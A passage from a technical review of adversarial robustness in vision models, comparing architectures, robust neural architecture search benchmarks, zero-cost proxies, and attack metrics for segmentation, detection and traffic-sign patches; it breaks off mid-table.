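Tang and colleagues recommend adversarial training especially for transformers and MLP-Mixers. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.3% to 57.8% for ResNet-50, but only from 66.6% to 60.1% for ViT-B/16. The half-adversarial version raised the aligned ViT-B/16's accuracy on unaltered images.

That gain probably came from fixing weak training. With the transformer recipe, half-adversarial training lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 75.1% to 74.7%, even though the training budget was much smaller. Adversarial examples may have substituted for the augmentation that the aligned model lacked. In the study by Bai and colleagues, where ResNet-50 and DeiT-S started with equal accuracy, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of each by about ten points.

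*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which compared 55 ImageNet models, also found that adversarial training was especially effective on transformers. But it reports a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within each design, whereas RobustART's ViT-B/16 improved on both.

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained 20 designs on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, this time using AdamW for all of them. Five of RobustART's twelve authors also worked on this paper. The team tested the models against changes in the same norm and in two norms not used in training. The scores in this table are shares of all images, so they are true robust accuracies.

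| Design | Family | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| ViT | Transformer | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| VGG | Convolutional | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| Swin | Transformer | 80.4% | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| WideResNet | Convolutional | 89.5% | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
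| ResNet | Convolutional | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| CvT | Transformer | 73.8% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The ResNet designs were most robust under AutoAttack, which reverses RobustART's ranking of ordinarily trained networks. The best transformers were most robust on the other two norms and therefore in the worst case. Liu and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks overfit to the kind of attack they trained on.

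The pattern has exceptions in both families. CvT, a transformer, came last of all 20 designs, while VGG, a convolutional network, finished just ahead of Swin, another transformer. The worst-case order also depends on the budgets. The ℓ2 budget was 1.5, three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the ResNets' disadvantage might be smaller at 0.5.

Liu and colleagues explain the transformers' advantage by weight sparsity, meaning that more of their weights are close to zero. They start from a bound on how badly a classifier can generalise to adversarial examples. If the classifier is linear and the p-norm of its weights is at most Θ, an attack with budget ε adds at most

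ε · Θ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

where d is the number of input values and n the number of training images. With p = 1, the term with d disappears. With p = 2, it is √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Limiting the 1-norm tends to produce sparse weights, and PVTv2 did have many weights near zero.

This explanation is plausible but has not been shown to be the cause. The bound concerns linear classifiers with two labels. Limiting the 1-norm to Θ also allows fewer classifiers than limiting the 2-norm to Θ, which by itself makes overfitting harder. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that several other comparisons of the two families report differences in performance without analysing what attention does during adversarial training.

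Network design also matters less than the rest of the training setup. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 28.0% to 45.8% across the 20 designs. RobustBench's top-ranked CIFAR-10 model reaches 73.7% and is also a WideResNet, but it is much larger and was trained with far more data.

### Separate tuning in 2025

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (August 2025) criticises RobustART and similar benchmarks for using a single set of training settings. It instead tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each network, with 140 minutes of computing time per configuration. The study adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks, covering 19 designs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. It used six small datasets, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each.

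The tests covered unaltered images, common corruptions, and AutoAttack under three norms. With full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, a convolutional network did best on every dataset. ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k and fine-tuned with TRADES, did best overall, with an average accuracy of 66.0% over the six datasets and five tests.

This doesn't mean convolutional networks are generally better. ConvNeXt, a 2022 design, borrows several features from transformers, including GELU. An ordinary ResNet-50 fine-tuned with TRADES came 65th of 80 configurations, and EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, came last.

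The comparison is clearer among large networks with the same kind of pretraining. The table shows their accuracy after fine-tuning with TRADES, averaged over all datasets and tests.

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 54.7% | – | 41.7% |
| ImageNet-22k | 66.0% | – | 30.7% |
| ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 56.7% | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, on ImageNet-1k | 55.4% | – | 30.9% |

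ViT-B did much worse than ConvNeXt-B in every row, but Swin-B, also a transformer, did better in the only row where all three appear. The study's main ranking, which awards points for each configuration beaten on each test, puts ConvNeXt-B slightly ahead of Swin-B in that row. A rule of choosing convolution over attention would therefore mislead someone deciding between these two.

Some of ViT-B's low scores may be tuning failures. It did worse after pretraining on the larger collection, while ConvNeXt-B did much better. Other results are erratic too. Starting from the same pretrained weights, a smaller ConvNeXt averaged 55% with TRADES and 30% with ordinary adversarial training. Computing time was also fixed, so slower networks were tuned over fewer settings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* defends this limit as realistic, which is fair for an engineer with a limited budget, but it makes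 the scores a less useful measure of the designs themselves.

The study also recommends hybrids of convolution and attention when the network has to be small, but this advice rests largely on one network, EdgeNeXt. The study lists EdgeNeXt as convolutional in its overview and as a hybrid in its results. The hybrid label is reasonable because EdgeNeXt mixes the two approaches. With that label, the small hybrids average 1,077 ranking points and the small convolutional networks average 645. If EdgeNeXt counts as convolutional, the hybrids average 888 and the convolutional networks 847.

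RobustART's 2021 ranking placed ViT ahead of both Swin and the convolutional networks on adversarial noise, but ViT did worse than ConvNeXt and Swin in the 2025 study. The 2025 study isn't a direct repeat, because it used pretrained networks, small datasets and adversarial training, and two of its five tests involve no attack. It shows that RobustART's ranking is a poor guide to choosing a network for adversarial fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the ranking was right for ordinary training.

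### Does VanillaBench settle the ranking?

VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones to measure how much clean accuracy each robust model loses. It does not rank designs by robustness, and the models differ in training as well as architecture, so it neither confirms nor overturns the earlier ranking.

The most robust ImageNet model in the collection is a large Swin transformer, with 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. This is weak evidence that the Swin design is more robust, because the model also uses MeanSparse, an operation whose apparent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 disappeared under an adaptive attack.

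All 30 ImageNet models have an ordinarily trained counterpart with the same design. Their clean accuracy ranges from 20.5 points below their counterpart's to 0.4 points above it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many comparisons use a related network rather than the same design. For example, Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 with the shallower and narrower WideResNet-40-8.

However, two models with the same design can still have different training recipes. For standard ImageNet networks, Bunzel used the ordinary accuracy from the original published recipes, even where newer weights with better training were available. A robust model trained with modern augmentation may therefore be compared with a standard model trained without it. In such cases, the measured loss of accuracy is smaller than if both models had used the better recipe.

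## Can searching over thousands of architectures find robust ones?

A search algorithm can find one of the most robust networks in a collection of thousands. When the networks are adversarially trained, searching only for ordinary accuracy works almost as well. In the best-studied collection, searching for robustness directly added 0.3 percentage points. With standard training, the choice of network matters far more, but even the best one misclassifies almost half of all images when an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 1/255.

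Neural architecture search (NAS) covers many more networks than comparisons of standard designs, which include a few dozen at most. A researcher defines a search space, a collection of networks made from the same parts, and an algorithm looks through it for a good network. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo et al., 2020), an early search for robust networks, found that dense connections between layers improved robustness. But in most search spaces, nobody can tell how close a search came to the best network, because training them all would take too long.

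### Every network in one search space

Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang published a search space in 2020, NAS-Bench-201, that is small enough to train completely. Its networks share a fixed outline and differ only in a small unit called a cell, which repeats throughout the network. A cell has four nodes, each of which holds an intermediate version of the image. One edge joins each pair of nodes, which makes six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations:

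- a convolution with a 3×3 filter
- a convolution with a 1×1 filter
- average pooling, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood
- a skip connection, which passes the values on unchanged
- zero, which removes the edge

Five choices on each of six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but many are effectively duplicates. For example, if every edge into a node is zero, nothing passes through that node, so the operations on the edges leaving it hardly matter. Counting each group of duplicates once leaves 6,466 distinct networks.

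The benchmark stores the results for every network in a table, so a search algorithm can look up a network's accuracy instead of training it for hours. Competing algorithms use the same results, and a researcher can repeat each search a hundred times with very little computation. Because the table includes the best network, researchers can also measure how close a search came to it. RobustART's sampled networks are less suitable for this because their weights came from shared supernets rather than separate training.

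The original table gave only clean accuracy. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) added robustness measurements by attacking all 6,466 networks after standard training. It used FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and APGD (the cross-entropy version of PGD in AutoAttack), each at several budgets. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which has photographs from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. On the dataset's interactive page, visitors can change one operation in a cell and see the effect on each accuracy.

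Among 408 networks with the same number of weights, mean accuracy under attack ranged from about 21% to 40%. Pooling, skip connections and the zero operation have no weights, so these networks all contain the same number of each kind of convolution. They differ only in where the convolutions are and which operations the other edges use. The range covers the extremes, so two typical networks would be closer together.

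### The same networks, adversarially trained

People who need a robust model would normally use adversarial training, so Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, retrained all 6,466 networks with it to create a dataset called NAS-RobBench-201. Each network trained for 50 epochs on images that a seven-step PGD attack had altered by up to 8/255. With three image datasets and three random seeds, this took about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 GPU hours, or roughly 12 years on a single GPU. The team then tested each network with FGSM and a 20-step PGD attack at 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255.

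To find out whether the two kinds of training favour the same networks, they used Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the networks on each of two measures and compares the ranks. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's two ranks. Suppose five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on clean accuracy and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 under attack. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The lowest possible value is −1, for the reverse order.

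The table shows how well five measures on CIFAR-10 match the ranking by PGD accuracy after adversarial training. All attacks use a budget of 8/255.

| Measure | Training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy | Adversarial | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy | Adversarial | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy | Standard | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | Standard | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | Standard | 0.382 |

PGD accuracy after standard training is the worst predictor of PGD accuracy after adversarial training. Wu, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a network chosen from the 2023 dataset may not be robust after adversarial training. That warning is fair for networks chosen by PGD accuracy. But clean accuracy after standard training predicts the ranking after adversarial training at 0.970, so the difference in training can't fully explain why PGD accuracy predicts so poorly.

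### Is the low correlation mostly noise?

A simpler explanation is that PGD at 8/255 defeats nearly every ordinarily trained network. If they all score close to zero, small chance differences decide their order. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 0.1% is ten images, and chance alone would typically move that count by about three. A ranking would place a network with 0.13% above one with 0.10%, even though the two are effectively tied.

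The other correlations support this explanation. After standard training, PGD accuracy correlates at only 0.322 with clean accuracy and 0.487 with FGSM accuracy, although all three measures come from the same trained networks. FGSM is too weak to reduce every network's accuracy to zero at this budget, and its ranking of the networks matches the ranking after adversarial training well.

Noise can't be the only cause, though, because two unrelated rankings of 6,466 networks would almost always have a correlation between −0.03 and 0.03, far below 0.382. Very poor networks may also distort the ranking. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right 10% of the time, and no attack can lower that, so it would rank above good networks whose accuracy PGD had reduced to zero.

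A smaller budget would allow a better test. At 1/255, the best ordinarily trained network keeps 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under APGD, which leaves room for real differences between networks. Most of the differences do seem real, because Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, could explain about two-thirds of the variation in APGD accuracy at this budget from measurements of the networks before training. That would be impossible if the variation were mostly noise. The published correlations between the two datasets cover only 8/255, so it is unclear how well rankings at 1/255 would carry over to adversarial training.

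### How much does a search for robustness gain?

Wu, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of searching their table. Local search moves from a network to a better one that differs slightly. Regularised evolution keeps a group of networks, makes changed copies of good ones and discards the oldest. Random search picks networks at random and keeps the best. Each search could look up 150 networks. The figures are PGD accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over 100 searches.

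| Search | Guided by clean accuracy | Guided by FGSM accuracy | Guided by PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | 47.8% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution | 47.6% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Random search | 47.0% | 47.1% | 47.1% |

The most robust network in the table, meaning the one with the highest average over all the attacks, scores 48.2% under this attack, though another network could score slightly higher. Guiding local search by PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy gained 0.3 points, or 30 images in 10,000. Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that searching by robust accuracy finds more robust networks. The direction is consistent, but the gain is too small to matter much in practice.

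Even random search came within 1.2 points of the best network. The best of 150 random picks from 6,466 networks ranks about 43rd on average, so dozens of networks must be nearly as robust as the best one. Clean and robust rankings agree less among the top networks than over the whole space, but the top networks are so similar that choosing a lower-ranked one sacrifices little robustness.

The ten most robust networks have 3×3 convolutions on most edges and a skip connection on one, so they are among the largest in the search space. Larger networks can usually fit both clean and adversarial examples better, which is probably one reason the two rankings agree.

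Avoiding bad networks matters more than finding the best one. Across the search space, accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 ranges from about 40% to 70%. Clean accuracy after standard training would be enough to rule out most of the poor networks. Seven-step adversarial training needs about eight forward and backward passes per batch, compared with one for standard training, so a developer could probably screen candidates with standard training and use adversarial training only on those that remain.

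The results look very different in the 2023 dataset, where the networks had standard training. The next table shows accuracy under APGD at 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Accuracy under APGD |
|---|---|
| Found by searching for clean accuracy | 18.7% |
| Found by searching for FGSM accuracy | 23.2% |
| Best in the space | 54.0% |

Searching by FGSM achieved only about an eighth of the possible improvement over searching by clean accuracy. A search guided by FGSM, a one-step attack, can't separate networks that resist only that attack from those that also resist stronger ones. A search guided by APGD would presumably come much closer to 54%.

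Even that network would be a poor substitute for adversarial training. The most robust network in NAS-RobBench-201 keeps 69.2% accuracy under PGD at 3/255, three times the budget. APGD is a somewhat stronger attack than PGD, but this is unlikely to account for such a large difference. The adversarially trained network does have lower clean accuracy, at 79.4%.

### Can anyone predict robustness before training?

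Adversarially training one network in this space took almost two GPU hours, and larger networks take far longer. Researchers have therefore looked for quick measurements of an untrained network, called zero-cost proxies, that predict how well it will perform after training. Most need only one forward and one backward pass on a small batch of images.

Jung and colleagues tested two such predictors. One uses the Jacobian, J, a table that gives the rate at which each output changes with each pixel value. For a small change δ to the image, the outputs change by about Jδ, and

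‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F · ‖δ‖₂

where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries in J. If this norm is small, a small change to the image can't move the outputs far.

The other predictor uses the Hessian, H, which contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. It describes how quickly the gradient itself changes:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

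The last term is at most half the largest eigenvalue of H times ‖δ‖₂². If this eigenvalue is large, the loss curves steeply upwards in some direction, so an attack may raise the loss much further than you would estimate from the gradient alone.

Both measures failed as predictors at larger budgets, because derivatives describe the network only near the original image and because strong attacks leave few differences between networks to predict. Suppose the correct logit leads by 1.8, and the absolute rates at which this lead changes with each pixel value sum to 300. A budget of 1/255 can then reduce the lead by about 300/255, or 1.2, and the network still classifies the image correctly. For a network with the same lead but twice the sensitivity, the reduction is 2.4 and the attack succeeds. At 8/255 the reductions are 9.4 and 18.8, so both networks fail and the measure no longer distinguishes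 them.

A small Jacobian norm doesn't by itself mean that a network is robust, because dividing every logit by two also halves the norm.

Lukasik and colleagues tested a wider set of 15 predictors on the 2023 dataset, including the two above, the number of weights, and measures of how differently an untrained network responds to different images. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate each network's accuracy after training. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the estimates explain. An R² of 0 means the estimates are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative R² means they are worse. All attacks use a budget of 1/255.

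| Accuracy to predict | CIFAR-10, top predictor alone | CIFAR-10, all predictors | ImageNet16-120, top predictor alone | ImageNet16-120, all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| FGSM | 0.41 | 0.88 | −0.003 | 0.65 |
| Square Attack | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| PGD | −0.31 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| APGD | 0.002 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10, a single measurement predicts clean accuracy well but does not predict accuracy under APGD. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that robustness is harder to predict than clean accuracy and requires combining several measurements. But on ImageNet16-120, a single measurement predicts accuracy under APGD slightly better than clean accuracy, and FGSM is the attack under which accuracy is hardest to predict. How hard robustness is to predict therefore depends on the dataset as well as the attack.

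The combined predictions also require more computation than they appear to. The random forest learned from 80% of the space, more than 5,000 networks that somebody had already trained and attacked. A developer with a new search space would first have to train and attack networks from it.

Newer predictors are designed to estimate robustness. *Zero-cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's initial weights to estimate an upper bound on its loss under attack. It reports that this estimate correlates with robustness more strongly than earlier zero-cost proxies do, and that searching with it is more than 20 times faster than leading robust NAS methods. *TRNAS* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) searched a space of about 10²⁰ networks in 0.02 GPU days, or roughly half an hour, and reports that the network it found outperformed those from other robust NAS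 methods.

These speeds are impressive, but nobody knows which of the 10²⁰ networks is best, so the ones the searches found could be much worse. The most useful check would be a comparison with random picks from the same space, given how well random search did in NAS-RobBench-201. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson et al., 2025) made a similar comparison while studying corrupted training data, and found that search methods without training chose networks that performed about as well as random ones. That study didn't measure resistance to adversarial examples, so its result is only a reason for caution.

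### NERO-Net and the limits of FGSM

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, searched for networks that are robust without adversarial training. They argue that adversarial training during a search hides how much the architecture contributes to robustness. Their search space is much less restricted than that of NAS-Bench-201, since it has no fixed cell and lets the connections, number of layers and filter counts vary.

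The search evolves a network over 100 generations. It begins with NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier evolutionary search, and makes four altered copies per generation. Each candidate trains for 10 to 30 minutes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Once the candidates are accurate enough on average, the search scores them by

F = 17 · C · A / (C + 16A)

where C is clean accuracy and A is accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, counting only images that the network first classified correctly. The best candidate had C = 87.5% and A = 33.3%, which gives a score of 0.798. Adding ten points to A would raise the score by 0.027, while adding ten points to C would raise it by 0.077. The formula therefore favours clean accuracy over robustness at this point, by nearly three to one.

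Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM because a stronger attack would push every candidate's score close to zero, leaving too little difference between them to guide the search. They also had to screen out networks that gave almost every image the same label. Such a network gets one class right, and an attack can hardly change its answers, so A can be very high even though the network is useless.

They then trained the best network and NSGA-Net for longer, with ten random seeds each. The published accuracies under attack exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack. The table converts these accuracies to shares of all test images.

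| Test | NSGA-Net, standard | NERO-Net, standard | NSGA-Net, adversarial | NERO-Net, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.6% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 38.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | – | – | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 0.3% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 61.2% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 (two of its attacks) | – | – | 51.6% | 59.7% |

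After standard training, the search improved accuracy under FGSM by almost seven points, but the network still misclassified nearly every image under PGD. In the 2023 dataset, searching by FGSM also gained little against a stronger attack. After adversarial training, the new network was six points less robust than the starting network under AutoAttack in the norm the search had used.

NERO-Net was eight points more robust under ℓ2, which the search had not used. Valentim and colleagues see this as an advantage of their approach, and it may be, but they compared only one evolved network with one baseline, so the gain could be a chance property of this network. They also suggest, plausibly, that NERO-Net needed different training settings because it has 26.7 million weights and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million, which would be easy to test.

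In NAS-RobBench-201, FGSM accuracy after standard training had a correlation of 0.937 with the ranking of networks after adversarial training, yet NERO-Net, which used FGSM accuracy to guide its search, did poorly under ℓ∞ attacks. A high correlation over thousands of networks comes mostly from separating bad networks from good ones. NERO-Net's search started from a good network and looked for small improvements in FGSM accuracy, and the correlation is a much weaker guide to such small differences. Repeated selection by FGSM can also favour networks that happen to resist that one attack.

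### Larger images and larger networks

After adversarial training, the networks in NAS-RobBench-201 ranked similarly on all three datasets. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest searching on a small dataset and using the result on a larger one. This seems reasonable for moving from 10 classes to 100 or 120, but the similar rankings are weak evidence that it would work for larger photographs, because ImageNet16-120 images have only a quarter as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. After standard training, the rankings under multi-step attacks barely agreed across the same datasets, so a robust network found on one may not be robust on another.

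Studies disagree about how well searched networks handle larger tasks. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared searched and hand-designed networks without adversarial training. The searched networks were more robust on small datasets and simple tasks, but the hand-designed ones were more robust as the data or task grew. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, report that their searched networks transfer well to complex tasks. This search targeted both accuracy and robustness, and the study used adversarial training, so both results can be right.

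Simple design rules may work as well as a search. In *Revisiting Residual Networks*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the parts of residual networks in controlled experiments and used the results to design new networks. Under a 40-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, the new networks' robust accuracy was at least 2.5 points higher than that of existing networks found by search. Such rules are also easier to apply at a different network size than a particular six-edge cell is.

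The small cells also leave out most of what has raised robustness on CIFAR-10, mainly larger networks and more training data. The best network in NAS-RobBench-201 scores about 25 points lower under PGD than the top RobustBench model does under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. More data can also make up for a smaller network. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 1 million synthetic images and a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million have almost the same robust accuracy, 63.35% and 63.38%. Their training methods also differ, but an engineer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from extra training data than from searching for a better cell.

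## How is robustness measured for object detection, segmentation and other vision tasks?

An attack on a classifier either changes the label or doesn't. A segmentation model labels every pixel and an object detector returns a list of boxes, so an attack may corrupt only part of the output, and the measured damage depends on how the evaluator combines the errors. Small changes to the whole image make nearly all ordinarily trained segmentation models fail. Attacks that put patches on objects are less reliable. In a large benchmark of traffic signs, a 10-inch square patch raised the share of signs that undefended detectors missed by 11 to 18 percentage points.

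### Counting wrong pixels

Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class, such as road, pedestrian or sky. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right class. The other common measure, intersection over union (IoU), looks at one class at a time:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels of that class that the model labels correctly, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number it misses. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over all classes, usually computed from pixel counts over the whole test set.

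Suppose a picture has 900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels, and the model labels all of them correctly. The table shows two attacks that each change 100 labels.

| Attack | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pedestrian becomes road | 90% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 100 road pixels become pedestrian | 90% | 88.9% | 50% | 69.4% |

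Pixel accuracy falls by 10 points both when the pedestrian disappears and when the model adds a false one, but mIoU falls by 55 points in the first case and 31 in the second. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that adversarially trained models are more robust on large objects than on small ones, so a model under attack can keep a high pixel accuracy while missing most pedestrians.

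### Why plain PGD wastes effort

To make an entire segmentation wrong, an attacker has to change the predicted class of more than 100,000 pixels at once. Plain PGD sums the cross-entropy loss over all of them and follows the gradient of the sum. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain why this works poorly in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. If the model gives a pixel's correct class a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − p. A correctly classified pixel with p = 0.95 contributes 0.05, while a pixel that is already wrong, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99. The wrong pixel's contribution is about 20 times as large, although the attacker has nothing more to gain from it. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this problem because there is only one label to change.

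Later attacks give pixels different weights in the loss. *SegPGD* (2022) multiplies the loss by 1 − λ for correctly classified pixels and by λ for misclassified ones. λ starts low and rises, so early steps concentrate on correct pixels and later steps give more weight to wrong ones, which helps keep them wrong. *CosPGD* (2023) weights each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With two classes, a pixel has a weight of 0.99 if the model assigns 90% probability to the right class, and 0.11 if it assigns 10%.

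Croce and colleagues combined three further attacks into an ensemble called SEA:

- One maximises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between prediction and label, a loss whose gradient shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong.
- One uses cross-entropy but leaves out every pixel that is currently wrong. Some of these pixels may flip back while the attack ignores them.
- One does the same but divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class, so that small classes count as much as large ones. In the example above, a pedestrian pixel would have nine times the weight of a road pixel.

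The last attack targets mIoU. An attacker can't optimise mIoU directly one image at a time, because it depends on the whole test set. But a class's IoU can't exceed its accuracy, TP / (TP + FN), since IoU has the same numerator and a denominator at least as large. Lowering the average class accuracy therefore lowers an upper bound on mIoU.

Each attack runs for 300 steps. It starts with twice the permitted perturbation budget, drops to one and a half times, and finishes within the permitted budget, which helps it avoid getting stuck. SEA then keeps the most damaging result for each image. It includes no black-box attack, so it could still overestimate the robustness of a model with masked gradients.

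### Do stronger attacks change the ranking?

Stronger attacks can expose segmentation models that aren't robust at all. DDC-AT, an early version of adversarial training for segmentation, had 26.9% mIoU under ten steps of the basic iterative method at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but 0.0% under SEA at half that budget.

The next table compares two adversarially trained models from the study by Croce and colleagues, both tested at 8/255 on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. UPerNet here uses a convolutional network, and Segmenter uses a transformer.

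| Attack | UPerNet, accuracy | Segmenter, accuracy | UPerNet, mIoU | Segmenter, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 37.6% | 41.7% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| SegPGD | 28.5% | 38.5% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| SEA | 26.4% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

By mIoU, UPerNet is slightly ahead under CosPGD and slightly behind under the two stronger attacks. These gaps are too small to matter much to someone choosing between the models. The drop in scores under the stronger attacks matters more, because testing with CosPGD alone would have made UPerNet look twice as robust by mIoU as it is.

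*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a pair of benchmarks for segmentation and detection, shows a clearer reversal. SemSegBench tests 76 segmentation models against PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, along with 15 kinds of corruption such as blur and snow. With 20 steps at 8/255, the attacks reduced almost every model's mIoU to about zero, so the results barely distinguish the models. Mask2Former kept slightly more than the others under PGD. But in a further test with 40 steps at only 2/255, it kept 0.35% mIoU, while a SegFormer model kept 3.8%.

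The paper explains that Mask2Former is merely harder to attack, which seems right. Its design doesn't produce a separate loss for each pixel, so SegPGD and CosPGD can't be run on it without rebuilding it. But the benchmark's main score is a model's lowest mIoU over all the attacks, and Mask2Former faced only one attack while most other models faced three. The paper still cites Mask2Former's lead over the much larger InternImage as evidence that size doesn't guarantee robustness. That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

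Models with large backbones (the networks that extract image features for later layers to turn into labels or boxes) did keep some of their mIoU under ℓ2 attacks, perhaps only because these attacks were much smaller. Twenty steps of length 0.1 can move an image by at most 2 in the ℓ2 norm, whereas changing every value of a 512 by 512 colour image by 8/255 moves it by about 28.

### Three ways to fool a detector

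An object detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. An attack can remove boxes, add boxes where there is no object, or change the labels. For a self-driving car, missing a stop sign and detecting one that isn't there are very different failures, but the usual metric doesn't distinguish between them.

The score for object detection is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a real object's box enough, for example with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. For each class, the evaluator sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the average AP over all classes.

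Suppose a detector correctly finds all ten stop signs in a test set, and an attacker then does one of three things.

| Attack | Real stop signs found | False stop signs | AP for stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides five signs | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Adds ten false signs with higher confidence | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Turns five into speed limits | 5 | 0 | 50% |

In the second row, precision rises to 50% only at the end of the list, but the standard calculation assigns each earlier point the highest precision reached later. AP also depends on the detector's confidence in each box. If the ten false signs had lower confidence than the real ones, AP would stay at 100%, even though a car that acted on every box would brake for all ten false signs.

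DetecBench, the other half of the 2025 project, attacks detectors with FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD. It covers 61 detectors, two datasets and 25 kinds of corruption. Its main score is the lowest mAP under the two iterative attacks, which doesn't show whether a detector missed objects or detected ones that weren't there. Higher mAP on unaltered images was at most weakly associated with higher mAP under attack.

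The team chose general attacks because attacks made for detectors often need adapting to each design. They argue this is enough because they want to compare detectors rather than measure exact robustness. That would hold if a weak attack missed about equally often on every model, but the Mask2Former result shows it may not.

### Patches on traffic signs

A patch has the same kind of threat model as the glasses and masks that attackers wear against face recognition, because the attacker can use any colour but only in a small area. To test patches on a large scale, *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) uses 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs from around the world. It renders a flat patch on each sign to match the camera's angle and the light in the photograph. The lighting step replaces each patch value P with αP + β, where α adjusts the contrast and β the brightness. The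 researchers chose these methods by comparing simulated patches with 44 photographs of real ones.

The attacker knows the detector's weights but has to design one patch from five example images and use it for every sign of the same type. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong label. The table shows how many signs each detector missed or mislabelled, with mAP for the largest patches in the last column. Patch sizes are in inches.

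| Detector | Training | No patch | One 10×10 | Two 10×20 | mAP, two 10×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
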